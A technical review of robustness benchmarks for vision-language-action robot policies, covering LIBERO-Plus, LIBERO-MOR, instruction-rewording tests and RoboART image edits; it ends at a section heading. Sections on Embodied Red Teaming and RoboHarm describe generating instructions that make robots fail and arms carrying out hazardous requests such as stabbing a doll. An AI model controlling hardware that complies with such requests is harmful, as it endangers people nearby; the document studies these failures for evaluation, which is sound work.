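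Models with one of these weaknesses don't always have the other. UniVLA has the best score of the ten with a changed starting pose but one of the worst with a moved camera. π₀ and π₀-fast differ mainly in how they encode movements, yet their camera scores are 50 points apart. *LIBERO-Plus* says these two models' diverse training makes them more robust, but that is hard to accept as a general rule when π₀ scores 15.8% on the camera axis and 6.6% on the robot axis.

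An average for one axis can also hide large differences between suites. With a moved camera, OpenVLA-OFT completed 88.3% of the LIBERO-Spatial tasks in the final test set, but 38.9% of the LIBERO-Object tasks.

The clean scores for OpenVLA-OFT and π₀ are identical to those Kim and colleagues published, so they may not come from fresh runs in the same software. Chen and colleagues measured a clean success rate of 92.5% for OpenVLA-OFT in their own set-up, almost exactly its score here with altered backgrounds. The apparent drop of 4.7 points on that axis could therefore be due to a difference in set-up. The drops of 60 to 90 points on the camera and robot axes are far too large to explain this way.

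### Turning a score into a diagnosis

A low score on the layout axis could mean that extra objects distract the policy or that it fails more often when the target has been moved. *LIBERO-Plus* tested these separately. Extra objects lowered success only slightly for π₀, π₀-fast, UniVLA and two other models. Success fell much further when the target was in a new place.

The paper concludes that the models have memorised positions rather than learned what the objects are. The results fit that conclusion, but moving the banana also requires a new movement, which adding a sponge to the table does not. A policy might recognise the banana in its new place but fail to reach it. A tester could separate these explanations by putting the banana where the policy has learned to pick up the mug. The policy would already have a suitable movement, so a failure would more clearly suggest that it hadn't recognised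 the banana.

Extra objects sometimes cause failures too. In one failure the paper illustrates, the model mistakes a nearby object for the plate. In another, the arm doesn't rotate enough to get around an extra object and hits it.

Another follow-up looked at lighting. Several models lost only about 10 points when the lights changed, which could mean they cope well with new lighting or that they hardly use the camera images. The team replaced every camera image with a black frame, and success fell to nearly zero, so the models do depend on the images. When the team blacked out only the camera that films the table, three models still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks using the wrist camera alone.

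*LIBERO-Plus* infers that the wrist camera makes these models tolerant of lighting changes, because its close-up view changes less when the lights do. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, lost between 50 and 72 points on the light axis, but they also differ from the tolerant models in many other ways. The closest comparison is between two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which lost 11.3 points with its wrist camera and 27.1 without it. By that measure, the wrist camera reduces the loss by about 16 points, much less than the gap between the two groups of models.

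Blacking out a camera shows that the wrist view is often enough by itself, but not that lighting affects that view less. Rendering the new lighting in one camera's images at a time would test this more directly.

For the same pair of models, the wrist camera helps more when the table camera moves. Success is 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. When the starting pose changes, however, the model without a wrist camera does better by 6.5 points. One possible reason is that a new starting pose also moves the wrist camera, so the model loses its familiar close-up view. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

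### Two changes at once

In a real kitchen, the light can be dim and the camera slightly off at the same time. For such combinations, *LIBERO-Plus* uses a compositionality gap that reduces to a short formula.

Let T be the sum of the four success rates: s₀₀ (clean), s₁₀ and s₀₁ (one change each) and s₁₁ (both). Suppose a tester runs the same number of rollouts in each condition and keeps only the successes. A share s₁₁/T of them had both changes, a share (s₁₀ + s₁₁)/T had the first change and a share (s₀₁ + s₁₁)/T had the second. The gap is the covariance of the two changes among these successes:

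Δ = s₁₁/T − (s₁₀ + s₁₁)(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/T².

Putting both terms over T² gives the numerator

s₁₁(s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁) − (s₁₀s₀₁ + s₁₀s₁₁ + s₁₁s₀₁ + s₁₁²).

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / T².

The gap is therefore zero when s₁₁s₀₀ = s₁₀s₀₁, which is when the two effects multiply.

Suppose the robot puts the banana in the bowl in 95% of clean runs, 60% with a shifted camera, 80% with a dimmed lamp and 40% with both. T is 2.75, so the gap is (0.40 × 0.95 − 0.60 × 0.80)/2.75², or about −0.013. This looks small partly because a covariance between two yes-or-no variables always lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Success rates are easier to interpret. If the effects multiplied, the robot would succeed in 0.60 × 0.80/0.95, or 50.5%, of runs with both changes, rather than the 40% observed.

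The team tested all 15 pairs of the six non-language axes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 rollouts for each condition. Taking 97.1% as the clean success rate, the success rate for every pair was between 3 and 13 points below what multiplying the two separate effects would predict. The largest shortfall was for a new background with a moved camera, where the predicted rate was 50.6% and the actual rate was 37.7%. The shortfall for a new background with a noisy image was nearly as large, at 51.1% instead of 63.1%. So a new background does little damage alone, but much more when the camera has also moved or the image is noisy.

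The paper's significance test gives p-values below 0.05 for 12 of the 15 pairs. The exceptions are light combined with layout, with background and with robot start. The test is cautious because it uses only the counts of successes. A calculation that also uses the failures puts all 15 below 0.05, provided the rollouts are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since they are variants of the same LIBERO tasks.

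If a moved camera and a dimmed lamp both make the agent fail the same hard tasks, adding the second change causes few further failures, and the gap would normally be positive. The gaps were negative throughout, which suggests that each change makes the other more harmful.

However, this depends on multiplication being the right baseline. For OpenVLA-OFT, moving the camera alone lowers success by about 40 points, and changing the starting pose alone lowers it by 58. If the losses simply added up, the model would never succeed with both changes. It succeeded in 19% of rollouts, which is still less than multiplication predicts.

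The CVPR supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* offers a partial explanation through attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a network weights most. In a drawer task, the map centres on the drawer when the scene is clean, becomes more scattered when the background changes, and misses the drawer when noise is added as well. These are a few selected images, so they illustrate a possible mechanism but don't establish it.

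### Graded changes in LIBERO-MOR

Chen and colleagues designed LIBERO-MOR to test more of the robot's control loop. *LIBERO-Plus* alters what the robot sees, what instruction it receives and where everything starts. LIBERO-MOR also alters the arm's readings of its own position and the commands before they reach the motors. Besides the twelve perturbations of vision and the physical scene, it has four of language, three of the position readings and three of the commands. Testing the seven models took 93,800 rollouts, including the clean runs.

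Its severities are fixed settings, unlike the difficulty levels in *LIBERO-Plus*. For example, motion blur uses a kernel of 5, 9 or 15 pixels, and a camera shift is at most 5°, 10° or 15° and 1, 3 or 5 centimetres. A tester can therefore plot success against severity and compare the shape of the curve across models.

Occlusion reduced success the most. A random polygon covered 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, and on average the models kept only 33% of their clean success rate. However, some of these tests may be impossible. If the polygon hides the target object for the whole rollout, no policy could find it from that camera. Chen and colleagues check that each rollout ran properly, but they don't report checking that the target stayed visible, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The mildest setting is more informative. With 10% of the image covered, UniVLA succeeded in 28% of rollouts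 and π₀.₅ in 62%.

Errors in the gripper's reported position came next, with models keeping 39% of their clean success rate on average. Delays of one, three or five steps between command and movement left them with 48%. Every model did worse as the delay grew, and at five steps they kept between 16% and 45%. A test set that alters only scenes and images would miss this weakness to delays, which an unreliable network connection could cause.

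Some of the severity curves differ sharply in shape. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model and perturbation | Clean | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, motion blur | 92.5 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 2.0 |
| UniVLA, motion blur | 79.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 95.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| TBD-VLA, missing position readings | 95.5 | 68.0 | 39.5 | 0.5 |
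| π₀.₅, camera shift | 97.0 | 68.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| π₀.₅, brightness | 97.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| π₀.₅, extra objects | 97.0 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 |

UniVLA almost never succeeds under even the mildest motion blur, which fits its low score on the noise axis of *LIBERO-Plus*. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds in more than half of its rollouts at that level, but gets steadily worse as the blur increases. TBD-VLA's performance doesn't change with stronger blur. A single average over the three severities would hide these differences.

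TBD-VLA has a different weakness. It almost never succeeds when all its position readings are replaced with zeros. Four of the other models, including UniVLA and π₀.₅, do about as well with all the readings missing as with a few missing. They may be robust to the loss, but a model that barely uses the readings would show the same result, just as a policy that ignores its instruction passes every paraphrase test.

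The camera-shift curve supports the main result of *LIBERO-Plus* with much smaller changes. π₀.₅ succeeded less than half as often with camera shifts of up to 15° as with shifts of up to 5°. Knocking the camera could easily cause a shift of that size.

AVA-VLA and CogACT effectively tied on the clean test, where AVA-VLA's one-point lead came from 190 successes against 188. CogACT led much more clearly on the altered tests, and its lead reached 17 points in those that disturb the position readings. The change in ranking is therefore less useful to know than the size of the gap on the altered tests, which the clean test did not show.

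### Large losses from barely visible changes

The brightness curve for π₀.₅ is strangely flat. Changing the light intensity by 0.75 lowered the model's score no more than changing it by 0.1, which lowered it by 23 points. The score fell about as much when the program saved the image as a high-quality JPEG or added 1% noise to the arm's commands. Across all 22 perturbations, π₀.₅ never scored above 76% at the mildest setting. Other models show much the same pattern.

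Its success also rose with more extra objects, from 75.5% with one to 93% with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that small reversals may come from chance or from a lucky effect on the arm's path. One rollout changes the success rate by half a point, so chance is a poor explanation for a 17.5-point rise.

*LIBERO-Plus* gives a reason to doubt that the models are this sensitive. OpenVLA-OFT completed 85.8% of tasks there under lighting changes that included coloured light and new shadows, but only 68.5% in LIBERO-MOR after the mildest change in brightness. It seems more likely that the clean and altered runs in LIBERO-MOR also differed in some way other than the intended perturbation.

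Many of the mildest changes lowered models' success rates by roughly a quarter relative to the clean runs, and LIBERO-Long makes up a quarter of the tasks. The results would look much like this if the limit of 220 steps had cut short the long tasks in most altered runs but not in the clean ones. This explanation is speculative, because Chen and colleagues state that the same limit applied to every run. Success rates for each suite would help to test it.

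Testers could also run each task through the perturbation software with every perturbation set to zero. If success still falls, the software is causing the loss. Until someone does this, the overall fall from 79–97% to 40–63% probably overstates how fragile these models are. Comparisons within the altered runs, such as mild against strong blur, are safer because any hidden difference is more likely to affect both.

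### What a rising score means

Before any extra training, the best of the ten models in the original *LIBERO-Plus* paper scored 69.6% on the final test set. By October 2026, a model trained only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations had reached 80.03%. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this model in *RoboSeed*. It is a version of ABot-M0 that combines a general vision-language model with a module for the geometry of the scene, and it scored 96.75% on the clean test. They ran each altered task once. Their records contain duplicate results for 101 tasks, but only three of these tasks had conflicting outcomes, which could change the total by only a few hundredths of a point.

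Developers can also reach nearly the same total by training on altered scenes, because the axes and the method for generating the scenes are public. *LIBERO-Plus* replayed the movements from LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes, kept the rollouts that still succeeded and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 of them. The table compares the results in per cent, and the totals include the language axis.

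| Model | Camera | Robot start | Noise | Layout | Light | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, standard data | 55.6 | 21.7 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 67.9 |
| The same model after training on altered scenes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 89.3 | 77.6 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 79.5 |
| ABot-M0, standard data | 65.7 | 60.8 | 90.2 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 80.0 |

The last two models have almost the same total but very different weaknesses. Training on altered scenes added 37 points on the camera axis but only 9 on the robot axis, because the team made new demonstrations by replaying recorded movements. A recorded movement still works when the camera moves, but it usually fails when the arm starts elsewhere or the target has moved, and the training set left out both of these changes. ABot-M0 gained far less on the camera axis but scored twice as high with a changed starting pose.

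A sceptic could attribute much of the improvement on the camera axis to training on the same type of change, with camera angles 5° away from those in the test. Training also included the type of change being tested on RoboTwin, a benchmark of two-armed tasks with a clean and a randomised version. Ma and colleagues trained six variants of ABot-M0 on demonstrations from both versions, and each variant's success rates on the two never differed by more than 0.8 points. They point out that this doesn't show that a model trained only on clean scenes would cope with randomised ones.

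A more hopeful interpretation is that training on varied scenes may stop a policy from relying on accidental details, such as the exact pixel where the banana usually appears. The 9-point gain on the robot axis is some evidence for this, because the training set contained no altered starting poses. However, the resulting 30.3% is slightly below the 31.9% of the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT, which is trained separately for each suite.

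In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that varied training can also help on unaltered tests. Their model completed 50.3% of RoboTwin's clean tasks after training on clean demonstrations alone, and 88.2% after they added randomised ones. But they added ten times as many demonstrations as they had started with, so the gain may come as much from quantity as from variety. A fair comparison would add the same number of clean demonstrations.

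Improvements on a physical robot are harder to dismiss as overfitting to a particular simulator. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, 2026) reports that robustness training improved a π₀-based model by 12.6 points on average across 17 perturbations in LIBERO. On a real arm under four types of perturbation, the trained model's success rate was 30 points higher than π₀'s, even when both had plenty of demonstrations. A designer also chose the real-arm perturbations, so the result is better evidence that the gains transfer from simulation to hardware than that they extend to unplanned changes.

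Both readings can be true of the same model, and the total score doesn't distinguish between them. Scores on axes that the developers left out of training are much better evidence, so ABot-M0's 60.8% with changed starting poses is more encouraging than the 92.8% that OpenVLA-OFT reached with moved cameras after training on such changes. But ABot-M0 is only one model, and Ma and colleagues didn't test which part of its design was responsible for the result.

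*LIBERO-Plus* removed tasks that most of its models could solve, which also complicates comparisons over time. The remaining tasks tend to be ones that were difficult for 2025 models, so a newer model with different weaknesses may score somewhat higher for that reason alone.

In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks often give limited or misleading assessments, and they offer a new one with graded levels of difficulty. A new benchmark like this can make the test unfamiliar again, but once developers know its types of change, they can train on those too. A more lasting approach would be for testers to keep some types of change private and for developers to state which types their training data included.

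## Instruction changes

Rewording an instruction is easier than rearranging a scene, but it is often harder to decide what the agent should do afterwards. The table shows the main kinds of change, using "put the banana in the bowl" as the original instruction.

| Change | Example | Correct behaviour | How the test can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Place the banana inside the bowl" | Same | A loose synonym, such as "dish" for "bowl", also fits a plate |
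| Typing errors | "Put the bannana in the bowl" | Same | An error makes another real word, such as "jug" for "mug" |
| Another language | "Pon el plátano en el bol" | Same | One word covers two objects, as Spanish *taza* covers cup and mug |
| More detail | "Pick up the banana, then lower it into the bowl" | Same | The robot can't carry out an added step |
| Less detail | "Put the fruit in the bowl" | Same | The scene also contains an apple |
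| Irrelevant text | "It's nearly lunchtime. Put the banana in the bowl" | Same | The added text amounts to a second request |
| Ambiguous request | "Put it in there" | Undetermined | The checker still accepts only the original goal |
| Blank | No text | Undetermined | The tester counts a completed task as good performance |
| Different goal | "Put the banana in the mug" | Different | The checker keeps the old goal, or the new goal is impossible |

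Ambiguous and blank instructions are neither behaviour-preserving nor behaviour-changing, because no single behaviour is correct. Testers use blank instructions to find out how much a policy depends on the wording, and a high success rate suggests that it depends too little.

Language models now write many of these rewordings and sometimes change the task by accident. *LIBERO-Plus* gives three rewrites of "push the plate to the front of the stove". One replaces familiar words with descriptions, so that the stove becomes "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". This omits the word "front", so a person might reasonably push the plate up to the control knobs, and the checker may record a failure if the arm does the same. Another rewrite adds "before turning on the burner" as a distraction. Turning on the stove is itself a task in that suite, so an agent that does so has not obviously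 misunderstood. The third, "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove", keeps the goal intact.

A validity filter can catch some of these mistakes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) used several language models to check that each paraphrase meant the same as the original. The benchmark tests reward models, which score how well a recorded robot attempt achieves a written goal. These models often scored the same recording differently when only the wording of the goal changed, and stronger rewrites made this worse. Larger models and models that reasoned explicitly had the problem too.

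When a vision-language model is the judge in a paraphrase test and also receives the new wording, a lower score could come from the judge and not the robot. Giving the judge the original wording every time avoids this problem. ROBORMBENCH used only English instructions, so it does not show how translation affects these scores.

### Why rewording did so little damage in LIBERO-Plus

The ten models in *LIBERO-Plus* lost 25.3 points on average when the instruction changed, and only new backgrounds caused a smaller loss. The abstract calls the models "largely insensitive" to language, which understates a 25-point loss. OpenVLA lost almost 50 points, but OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6, and the team investigated why.

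They considered three explanations. The model might be good at understanding new wordings, it might match a few keywords to a familiar task, or it might hardly use the instruction because the image is enough to identify the task. They thought keyword matching unlikely, since success hardly fell even on rewrites that replaced the keywords. Keyword matching is still possible, though, because a language model may represent "bowl" and a description of a bowl in similar ways.

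To test the third explanation, they ran OpenVLA-OFT with a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on LIBERO-Object, where the arm picks up a named grocery item and puts it in a basket. The image alone must have been enough to identify the task.

The team then changed the goal by replacing the target in both the instruction and the checker with another object from the same scene, so that "pick up the alphabet soup" might become "pick up the butter". Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the rollouts they examined, the arm carried out the original task. For example, it put the alphabet soup in the basket when told to put the butter there.

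If a model understood "butter" but had never learned to reach the butter's location, we would expect the arm to fumble near the butter, not deliver the soup. The replacement objects in the published examples are also targets in other LIBERO-Object tasks, so neither the words nor the objects were new.

This explains why OpenVLA-OFT completed 99% of the reworded LIBERO-Object tasks in the final test set. The apparent robustness was neglect of the instruction.

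The team's results for the four suites don't support its stronger conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely. The table shows percentage success rates on reworded instructions in the final test set.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.5 | 99.0 | 53.2 | 87.0 |
| Nora | 63.8 | 76.4 | 56.6 | 64.0 |
| UniVLA | 83.9 | 86.9 | 45.6 | 64.2 |
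| π₀ | 58.8 | 70.0 | 39.3 | 68.4 |
| π₀-fast | 84.2 | 71.5 | 47.3 | 43.6 |

None of the ten models completed more than 57% of the reworded LIBERO-Goal tasks, which all start from the same scene. When the image doesn't show which task to do, these models use the instruction, and rewording it lowers their success rate. This effect is harder to see in the average over four suites because a policy can often complete the tasks in the other suites without the instruction.

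Training on rewordings helped only a little. After the team trained OpenVLA-OFT on altered demonstrations, including reworded ones, it completed 55.1% of the reworded LIBERO-Goal tasks, up from 47.6%.

OpenVLA-OFT scored much higher, 88%, on Darwish and colleagues' paraphrases of the same ten tasks. Those paraphrases may have been simpler, and *LIBERO-Plus* leaves out many tasks that were easy for its models.

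The blank test's result on LIBERO-Goal is hard to explain. The team reports a large drop only on LIBERO-Long, but a policy without an instruction has to guess which of LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks to do, so it should succeed about one time in ten. Either the team overlooked a large drop there, or something else in the set-up revealed the task. The blank result is most convincing for LIBERO-Object, where the goal-replacement test supports it.

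### Later tests and attempted repairs

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), published the same month as *LIBERO-Plus*, describes much the same behaviour. When its team replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm followed nearly the same path as before. When they removed the salad dressing and kept the instruction, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot.

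Training data may be the cause. If a scene almost always appears with the same instruction, a network can learn which movement goes with the scene and gain little from the words. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a model with the instructions hidden. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the model succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a model that received instructions. This shows that the benchmark hardly requires language, but the second model may still have used its instructions, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways.

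A goal-replacement test is better evidence about a particular model. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark built around such tests. Each new instruction makes sense in the scene but asks for something different from the task the model learned there. All the models tested did poorly and tended to fall back on the tasks they were trained on.

The team also proposes a repair that needs no retraining of the original model. At each step, one branch predicts a movement from the image and instruction, and a second branch predicts one from the image alone. The robot executes a mixture of the two. Guidance methods of this kind usually start from the image-only prediction and enlarge the difference that the words make:

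a = a_image + w · (a_both − a_image), with w > 1.

Suppose the image alone would send the gripper toward the bowl, and adding "in the mug" moves the next target 1 cm toward the mug. With w = 3, the target moves 3 cm. The method can strengthen a weak response to language in this way, but it has no effect if the words don't change the prediction.

π₀.₅'s results in Darwish and colleagues' tests suggest that broader training helps more with paraphrases than with new requests. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) covers both general VLA models and models built specifically to follow instructions better. It separates what a robot should do from how it should do it. For the banana task, "put it in the bowl" is a "what" instruction, and "approach from the left" is a "how" instruction.

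The study tested "how" instructions offline, under controlled and favourable conditions, and as interventions while the robot was working. Both kinds of model fell short in both settings. The study suggests that models learn in training to use an instruction mainly as a label for a task, so they don't learn how its wording should shape the movement. Such a model could pass a goal-replacement test and still be hard for a user to correct.

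Testers can also hold the instruction fixed and change the image. *LA4VLA* (2026) removes the image, swaps in an unrelated one or uses one that conflicts with the instruction. It uses instructions for short movements, such as "transport the object horizontally to the left", because the words alone determine the direction. "Put the banana in the bowl" wouldn't work, because the arm needs the image to find the banana. If the predicted direction changes with the image, the policy is probably relying on visual cues. The test would suit the policy that still pushed a block to the right when Anwar and colleagues changed "right" to "left" in the instruction.

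### Extra text and missing details in LIBERO-MOR

Chen and colleagues included four language perturbations in LIBERO-MOR, each at three strengths. They swapped words for synonyms with a probability of 20%, 50% or 85%, and corrupted 3%, 10% or 24% of characters. They added one, two or three distracting clauses to the original instruction. To make instructions ambiguous, they removed descriptions and relations between objects with a probability of 25%, 60% or 92%. The table shows success rates in per cent at the middle strength for six of the seven models.

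| Model | Clean | Synonyms | Typing errors | Distracting text | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 0.5 | 59.0 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.5 | 52.5 |
| π₀.₅ | 97.0 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 64.5 | 42.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 | 40.0 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 52.0 | 37.5 |

The distracting text had the most uneven effect. With a single added clause, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 1 of 200 rollouts and AVA-VLA in 3, while the other five models kept roughly 60–73% of their clean success rate. Only part of that loss is due to the text, since almost any mild change in LIBERO-MOR lowers success by about a quarter. π₀.₅ scored 69% with one distracting clause and 74% with the mildest image noise, so the clause itself may account for only about five points of the drop.

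OpenVLA-OFT's collapse also complicates the finding that it neglects its instructions. LIBERO-Object makes up a quarter of the LIBERO-MOR tasks. If the text had no effect on the model there, an extra clause would not have hurt its performance, and the model would have succeeded in many of those 50 rollouts. Perhaps a blank instruction leaves the model's usual behaviour in place while unfamiliar text disrupts it.

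The failure could also be a technical fault. *LIBERO-Plus* includes rewrites with irrelevant context, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites still completed 98.5% of its reworded LIBERO-Object tasks. Chen and colleagues list the formatting of instructions among the things to investigate. A tester could first add a neutral sentence, such as "it is sunny today", and then a competing request of the same length. If both reduce success to zero, the meaning of the added text isn't the problem.

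Typing errors did more harm as they became more frequent. At the strongest setting, the program corrupts about seven of the 31 characters in "put the wine bottle on the rack". TBD-VLA's success rate fell from 62% at the mildest setting to 24.5% at the strongest, while OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 66.5% to 58%. OpenVLA-OFT might be better at reading misspelt words or might depend less on the wording. Synonyms made less difference. Raising the probability of replacement from 20% to 85% lowered TBD-VLA's success rate by 5.5 points and π₀.₅'s by 2.5.

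Results on the ambiguous instructions are the hardest to interpret. Chen and colleagues deliberately keep the original goal and checker when they remove information from the instruction. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot might have to pick up "the black bowl next to the ramekin" when there is a second, identical bowl elsewhere. If the program removes "next to the ramekin", either bowl fits the request, but the checker accepts only one, so an agent can do what the instruction says and still fail. The best response might be to ask which bowl the user means, but a VLA model that outputs only movements can't do that.

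This puts the highest fair score below 100%. Suppose the program removes only the phrase that locates the bowl. At the strongest setting, it does so in 92% of LIBERO-Spatial rollouts, which make up a quarter of the total. An agent that follows instructions perfectly and chooses between the bowls at random would fail half of those rollouts and lose 0.25 × 0.92 × 0.5, or about 11.5 points overall. If the program also removes destinations, the limit is even lower, because "Put the bowl" fits four of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks.

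A policy can succeed on this test while ignoring the instruction. If it has memorised which bowl to pick up in each scene, it still succeeds after the words that identify the bowl are removed. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.5% at the mildest setting and 61% at the strongest, which would be consistent with such memorisation. TBD-VLA also stayed level, but at about 38%. If missing details caused its failures, removing far more of them should have caused more failures, so the failures may have another cause.

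Testers could find the real limit by showing people the same scenes with the shortened instructions and recording which goals they consider acceptable. The checker could then accept any of those goals. Without that, the ambiguous tests shouldn't count toward an overall score for language robustness.

### Embodied Red Teaming

In these tests, the designers fix the kinds of rewording in advance. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, used the robot's failures to guide the next batch of instructions. They wanted N instructions c₁, …, c_N that a policy π could feasibly carry out but would fail, and that differed from one another. They wrote this as minimising

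Σᵢ R(π, cᵢ) − Div(c₁, …, c_N),

where R is the success rate on an instruction and Div measures variety.

The method approximates this with a loop. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives an image of the scene and a brief task name such as `turn_off_light`, and writes challenging instructions for the task. It produces five sets, and a program keeps the most varied one. The robot attempts every instruction in that set, and the simulator's checker scores the attempts. The instructions that failed go into the next prompt as examples, so GPT-4o tends to write more like them. (The printed formula for Div measures how similar the instructions are, so maximising it would choose the least varied set. The team presumably meant the opposite.)

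Karnik and colleagues tested 3D-Diffuser, a robot model with about 200 million parameters, on two simulated benchmarks. On CALVIN, which has 27 tasks and 400 instructions from crowd workers, the model's success rate fell from about 90% on the original instructions to 53% on the generated ones. It was 66.9% when GPT-4o only rephrased the original instructions. On the 18 tasks of RLBench, the success rate fell from 79% to 3%. RLBench builds its instructions from templates, and they suggest that training on such uniform wording left the model unprepared for other phrasings.

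OpenVLA, which has about 7 billion parameters, also did badly. Its success rate at picking up a Coke can in the SimplerEnv simulator fell from 76% with the benchmark's single instruction to 30.8% with generated ones.

The RLBench and OpenVLA tests used only the first batch of instructions, without feedback from failures, so those drops show how the models handled varied wording before any search for their weaknesses. On CALVIN, the feedback loop lowered success further. Instructions refined against 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success rate of GR-1, a different model, so the two probably share some weaknesses. GR-1 did better on plain rephrasing, which Karnik and colleagues attribute to its broader training on video and language.

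Many of the hardest instructions contained extra steps, unusual words or adverbs. "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself" never worked for opening a drawer. "Check for obstructions, then apply force to close the drawer snugly" worked about 1% of the time. The team found no clear pattern for OpenVLA. The model succeeded with "grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" and failed with "use your gripper to gently grasp the can". GPT-4o wrote new instructions for each starting position, and OpenVLA fails about a quarter of the time even with the original wording, so individual failures like this one may have nothing to do with the wording.

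The team relied on the prompt to keep instructions feasible, but some look doubtful. For the task of pushing an object into a drawer, their list of hardest instructions includes "start by identifying the drawer and open it fully". If the success check required an object to enter the drawer, a robot that followed this instruction would fail. Using failed instructions as examples for the next batch can make the problem worse, because invalid instructions also fail and are included.

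Karnik and colleagues suggested patching a model by adding the failed instructions to its training data. The *LIBERO-Plus* team trained on reworded instructions and saw a small gain on LIBERO-Goal, which suggests that such training won't be enough by itself. Later work has also produced searches that collect many different kinds of failing instruction, and fixed paraphrase tests such as LIBERO-Para, a 2026 benchmark cited in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

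### Hazardous requests in a single wording

RoboHarm, which the company Robocurve published in September 2026, tests whether AI models controlling robot arms will carry out five hazardous requests, but it words each request only one way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll and none of the other 80 requests. As Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* points out, only the doll request names a violent act, and only it has a human-like target, so the test can't show which of the two led to the refusals. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) extended RoboHarm to seven models and gave them all the same instructions, including "stab the thing that's not the bread please". Asking for the same act without the word "stab", and asking the robot to stab the bread instead, would help separate the effects of wording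 and target.

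## Edited camera images checked against real robots

A simulator can test a policy only in scenes that someone has built, and matching those scenes to a real robot's camera images can take months. Testing on the robot itself means moving lamps and swapping tables by hand. Testers can avoid some of this work by editing photographs from the robot's cameras. An image editor can turn the table blue or add a trash can in seconds, but the tester then has to predict from a still picture whether the arm would succeed.

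Google DeepMind has published two methods for making that prediction and checked both against physical robots. RoboART, from February 2025, estimates how unfamiliar an edited image is to the policy. The other method, from December 2025, generates a video of the whole attempt, with the edited image as its first frame.

### How RoboART predicts success

The method in *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) needs the policy, its success rate on the clean test, and photographs taken at the start of clean attempts. Some of the photographs form a reference set, which can come from the training data. The policy must not have trained on the rest.

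The tester chooses a change and writes an editing prompt for it. To add a trash can, for example, the tester asks for one at the edge of the mat that matches the lighting and doesn't cover or alter any of the objects. Imagen 3, Google's image generator, then makes four edited versions of each held-out photograph.

Some edits go wrong, so a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, acts as the validity filter. It receives the original photograph, the four edits and a shortened prompt, and picks the best edit that shows the requested change. If none does, the tester discards the photograph. Majumdar and colleagues shortened the prompt because the model rejected many acceptable edits when given the full one. The filter doesn't use the policy's results, so it can't directly select images on which the policy does well. But if the editor fails mostly on cluttered tables, the filter would remove those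 scenes, which could make the test easier.

Next, RoboART compares each edited image with the reference set. Before a policy chooses a movement, it converts what it observes into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. If u and v are the embeddings of two images, the distance between them is

1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. An image's anomaly score is its average distance from the k most similar reference images, with k usually 5 or 10. Because the embedding comes from the policy under test, a change that the policy barely registers should raise the score very little, even if it looks dramatic to a person.

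In the last step, RoboART flags every edited image that scores above a threshold and predicts that the policy's success rate will be the share of images not flagged. It sets the threshold so that the same rule, applied to unedited images, gives roughly the policy's success rate on the clean test, R. With n held-out unedited images, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)R⌉-th smallest of their scores, where the brackets mean rounding up.

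Suppose the policy succeeds in 65% of clean attempts and the tester has 100 held-out clean images. Then 101 × 0.65 is 65.65, so the threshold is the 66th smallest score, and 34 of the 100 clean images score above it. The tester then edits all 100 images to make the table blue. If 72 of the edited images score above the threshold, the predicted success rate is 28%.

The formula comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that here limits the detector to flagging new clean images at most 35% of the time. It doesn't guarantee this for edited images. The threshold makes the number of flagged clean images match the number of failures, but the arm may not fail on those same 34 images. Using the detector to predict failures assumes that when a change makes more images unfamiliar, the policy fails more often by about the same amount, and only real attempts can show whether this is true.

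### Twelve conditions on a physical arm

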